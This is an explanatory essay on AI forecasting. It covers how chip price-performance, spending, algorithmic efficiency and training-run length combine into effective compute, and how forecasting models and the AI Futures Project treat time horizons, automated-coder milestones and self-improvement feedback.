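From 2023 to 2025, the price-performance of AI chips grew at a continuous rate of about 0.40 a year, which is equivalent to 49% annual growth. In the table, the rate starts at 0.40 and then stays constant, falls by a tenth each year (0.40, 0.36, 0.324 and so on) or rises by a twentieth each year (0.40, 0.42, 0.441 and so on). The total gain is e raised to the sum of the yearly rates. In the falling case, the first five rates add up to 1.64, so price-performance improves by a factor of e^1.64, or about 5, over five years.

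| Years | Rate falls by a tenth each year | Constant rate | Rate rises by a twentieth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5-fold | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| 10 | 14-fold | 55-fold | about 150-fold |
| 20 | 34-fold | about 3,000-fold | about 550,000-fold |

After five years, the highest gain is less than twice the lowest. Ordinary shocks matter far more than the form of growth over such a short period, since they caused five-year changes in transistor prices to range from 2.7-fold to 56-fold. After 20 years, the highest gain is about 16,000 times the lowest, and the form also matters much more than the starting rate. Starting at 0.30 instead of 0.40 would reduce the gain in the constant case only about sevenfold.

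In the falling case, the rates add up to at most 4, so the gain never exceeds 55-fold. The formula for the rising case has no ceiling, though physical limits would probably stop the growth before year 20.

### From chips to measured ability

Better chips let AI developers buy more operations per dollar. A developer's training compute depends on this, on how much the developer spends and on how long the chips run. Algorithmic efficiency then determines how much the developer gets out of that compute. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance.

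Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency are rough. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell five- to tenfold a year for the most cost-effective models. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at models that anyone can download and run. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a threefold gain a year. That figure is for running models, but Epoch AI also uses threefold for training them, with an interval of twofold to sixfold.

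| Step | Growth per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49-fold | 0.40 |
| Spending on training | 3.5-fold | 1.25 |
| Training compute | about 5-fold | about 1.65 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold | 1.10 |
| Effective compute | about 15-fold | about 2.75 |

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute but only about 15% of the growth in effective compute. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone, from twofold to sixfold, spans 1.10 in the continuous growth rate, almost three times the contribution of chips. If chip progress slowed by a tenth each year while the other rates held, effective compute would reach its expected five-year level only about seven weeks late.

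The last step, from effective compute to ability, usually follows a power law. A language model's prediction error is roughly

error = a × C^(−b),

where C is compute and a and b are constants. Suppose b is 0.05. Multiplying compute by five then multiplies the error by 5^(−0.05), or 0.92, whatever the starting point. If compute grows fivefold every year, the error falls by about 8% every year. If compute instead rose by the same amount each year, the error would fall by 3.4% as compute went from one unit to two, but by only 0.5% as it went from nine to ten. Steady improvement therefore depends on exponential growth in compute, and a slowdown in that growth should show up as smaller yearly gains.

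### When spending stops growing

Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in a little over nine years. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that investment, power and chip production can all keep up with current trends until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trends might end earlier. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts an earlier slowdown. It puts growth in the world's AI compute at 3.4-fold a year in the past, about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, and attributes the decline mainly to a shortage of EUV lithography machines.

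Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Because compute and the horizon had both grown exponentially since 2019, these assumptions imply that the horizon is proportional to a power of effective compute, with an exponent they estimate at about 0.45. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

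Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods hardly varied. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and tests. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

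OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. In a forecast based on these projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them takes place after the slowdown. The forecast assumes that chip price-performance keeps growing at its rate from 2018 to 2025, so the delay comes entirely from slower growth in spending.

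If spending stopped growing, better chips would become the main source of new compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at almost the same rate, so horizons would then double about every 1.7 years, roughly the doubling time of the chips. The next table applies the three forms of growth from the start of the section to a model with a 16-hour horizon, assuming 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

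| Growth of chip price-performance | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rate falls by a tenth each year | 8 years | never |
| Constant rate | 6 years | 12 years |
| Rate rises by a twentieth each year | 5 years | 10 years |

In the falling case, the horizon levels off at about five months. The form of chip progress would then determine whether some milestones arrive at all, whereas today spending obscures most of the form's effect.

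These dates may be too late. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year even without extra money for experiments, the horizon would grow at 0.45 × (0.40 + 1.10), or about 0.68 a year, and double roughly every year. Horizon growth has also become less closely tied to growth in training compute. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but have doubled about every four months since 2024, with no matching jump in the growth of training compute.

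Spending also affects capability after training, because models that reason at length cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as the headline scores. A limit on budgets would therefore slow measured progress even if training compute kept growing.

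### The longest useful training run

A developer whose budget has stopped growing could still get more compute by training for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated how long that would make sense. Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline T and buys all the chips at the start, at time S. Price-performance grows at rate k, so the compute per dollar is

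H0·e^(kS) × (T − S).

Waiting raises the first factor, chip performance, and reduces the second, training time. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives k(T − S) = 1, so the best run lasts 1/k years. For a run of that length, waiting one more week improves the chips by the same percentage as it shortens the training time.

At the rate of hardware improvement the paper used, 0.281 a year, the best training run lasts 3.6 years. At 0.40 a year, it would last 2.5 years. If the rate had started at 0.40 and fallen by a tenth each year for ten years, to 0.14, the best run would last about seven years, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

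Other kinds of progress give developers more reason to wait. Better algorithms add their own growth rate to k, which reduced the limit to 1.2 years in the original calculation. Growing budgets reduce it further, to 6.5 months if a developer has to fix the hardware in advance and to 10.2 months if it can buy more chips during the run. The second limit is longer because the developer can benefit from a larger budget without delaying the run. Epoch AI's later estimate of 8.6 months leaves out growing budgets and uses threefold algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold hardware progress a year. Most of that combined progress comes from algorithms, so the limit would rise only to about 11 months if chips stopped improving.

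This limit may soon slow compute growth. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A separate breakdown found that training compute had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with longer runs contributing 1.53-fold. Without longer runs, it would have grown about 2.7-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that requires more money and power.

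But developers have not behaved as the formula assumes. Across 95 training runs in Epoch AI's records, the chips were on average 2.5 years old and delivered about half as many operations per dollar as the best available. Longer runs also consistently got more compute per dollar, which suggests that most developers stopped well before the optimum. New chips appear only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks seldom gets a developer a better one. Developers can also use or rent out their chips after a run, which makes buying late much less costly than the formula implies. The longest run in the sample lasted six months. The formula therefore describes developers' choices poorly, but it may still work as an upper limit on run length, since the wish to release a model early only shortens runs.

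### How forecasting models treated hardware

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when developers could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. She assumed trends for growth in compute and progress in algorithms, so her calculation did not include AI speeding up research.

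Tom Davidson added feedback by dividing research on AI software and hardware into many tasks that AI could gradually take over, so growth in effective compute could accelerate. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his preferred settings originally gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can. Putting in the faster growth of compute and algorithms since then, without changing the model's structure, moves the date about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

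Assuming a constant growth rate is harmless in forecasts of only a few years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, assumed that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, later built a model that runs for decades, in which the growth of both compute and human labour slows. The group notes that this slowdown can make the forecast less certain if progress falls behind schedule, because the remaining progress then takes more years at the slower rates of the 2030s.

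The assumed form of growth in the time horizon affected the forecast more than the slower growth of inputs did. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model assumes slower growth in compute and staff than the group's earlier model did, which delayed a similar milestone by about a year. But when Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, replaced superexponential growth of the horizon with exponential growth and kept his other settings, the forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With exponential growth and the recent four-month doubling time, the forecast was 2030.

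Thomas Kwa found an even larger effect in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing one parameter, which controls how the difficulty of each doubling changes, could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model leaves out the time horizon and uses eight parameters instead of 33. In it, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly. The share of AI research that AI can do follows a logistic curve in effective compute and never quite reaches 100%. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and it depends mostly on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how much more effective compute each further step of automation needs.

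In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and then changed its method. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

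In its next update, the group gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. It assumed that uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The total would be 25 months if each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, and 18 months if each took 10% less time. The form of growth matters little here because the milestone is only about four doublings away.

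The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all led to similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same forecasters chose the settings for all three and combined them with the same model of effective compute. Current uplift is also hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low.

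### The forms of the capability measures

The same growth in effective compute can produce differently shaped curves, depending on how capability is measured. If effective compute grows exponentially and prediction error follows a power law in compute, the error falls by a constant percentage each year. Under the same growth, a time horizon that follows a power law in compute doubles at regular intervals. The score on a single test usually follows an S-curve, because scores can't exceed 100%. None of these shapes shows by itself whether underlying progress is speeding up or slowing down.

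The main argument for a superexponential horizon is that AI systems may eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. But this argument gives little indication of when growth should become faster than exponential. The faster growth since 2024 also has another plausible explanation. Developers began to spend much more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, they can't keep raising its share. Other measures also began to grow faster at about the same time, including some that nobody expects to be superexponential.

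The table starts with METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of four months. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months ahead | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 | about 770 hours | about 5,000 hours |
| 40 | about 12,000 hours | infinite |

The two curves are only 30% apart after a year, but by then both are far beyond what METR can measure. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That estimate has no upper limit, so it fits either curve. To tell the curves apart, METR would need many longer tasks and would have to pay skilled people to complete each one, so the cost rises with the horizon. The evidence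 against a logistic curve is stronger, because newer models have already passed the ceiling of the one that Ge and colleagues fitted.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, has grown linearly. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

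The ECI can rise in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. With the index rising 14 points a year and the horizon doubling three times a year, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points. The AI Futures Project treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, about 12 if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Better chips alone would then add 2 points a year, and chips and algorithms together about 8. If spending stops growing, the line should therefore look much flatter within a year or two, unless faster algorithmic progress makes up for it.

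The index is better than the time horizon for detecting such a change because it does not depend on a single set of tasks with a fixed maximum length. But its unit has no natural meaning. The statistical method behind the index determines how much harder a test must be to count as one point, so a straight line partly results from the scale.

### Feedback from AI to research

If AI speeds up AI research, effective compute can accelerate without faster growth in chips or spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such feedback would sustain itself. Suppose the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay constant. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is its yearly improvement divided by its current level. If a 1% rise in efficiency also raises the yearly improvement by 1%, the growth rate stays the same and efficiency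 grows exponentially. If the improvement rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates, and if it rises by less, growth slows.

Two effects determine that percentage. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with research. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

(effect of past discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

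Suppose the first effect is 0.4, meaning that 1% more efficiency raises the yearly improvement by 0.4% without help from AI. If AI adds 0.3, the total is 0.7 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If AI adds 0.8, the total is 1.2 and the rate rises. Exponential growth requires a total of exactly 1, so it is again a borderline case rather than the natural result of feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition currently requires each additional ECI point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from engineers since coding agents appeared suggest that the actual increase is about 9%. Over a year in which the index rises 14 points, productivity would have to grow about sevenfold to meet the condition, but at 9% per point it would grow a little over threefold. The ECI's straight-line growth also suggests that the condition is not met, because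 a strong self-sustaining loop should have made the index accelerate. This is weak evidence on its own, since harder research problems could have hidden some of the feedback.

The 9% figure relies on engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work, and METR has found that programmers tend to overestimate this. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing, so the condition could be met soon. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

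AI companies are using more AI in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of development to AI, though full self-improvement is not inevitable. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. But usage doesn't measure how many useful discoveries the research produces. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects each additional agent to bring more repetition and waste, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds no consensus among experts on whether automated research will accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the question because each side interprets the data using different assumptions.

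Hardware could become a bottleneck because AI agents can propose more experiments than a company has chips to run. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, progress does not become self-sustaining even after AI has automated all AI research. If the AI's judgement about which experiments to run were the only thing that kept improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, continued progress depends on more compute, so the growth of chips and spending would still matter after full automation.

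AI could also speed up chip research, but the effect of a single boost would be temporary. By the earlier estimate, each doubling of chip density has taken about 14% more research than the last. If AI doubled the effective number of researchers once, the doubling time would halve at first, then return to its old length after about five doublings. Keeping the faster pace would require research effort to keep growing. Manufacturers would also have to build new machines and factories before anyone could buy the better chips, so research by AI would probably improve software well before it improved hardware.
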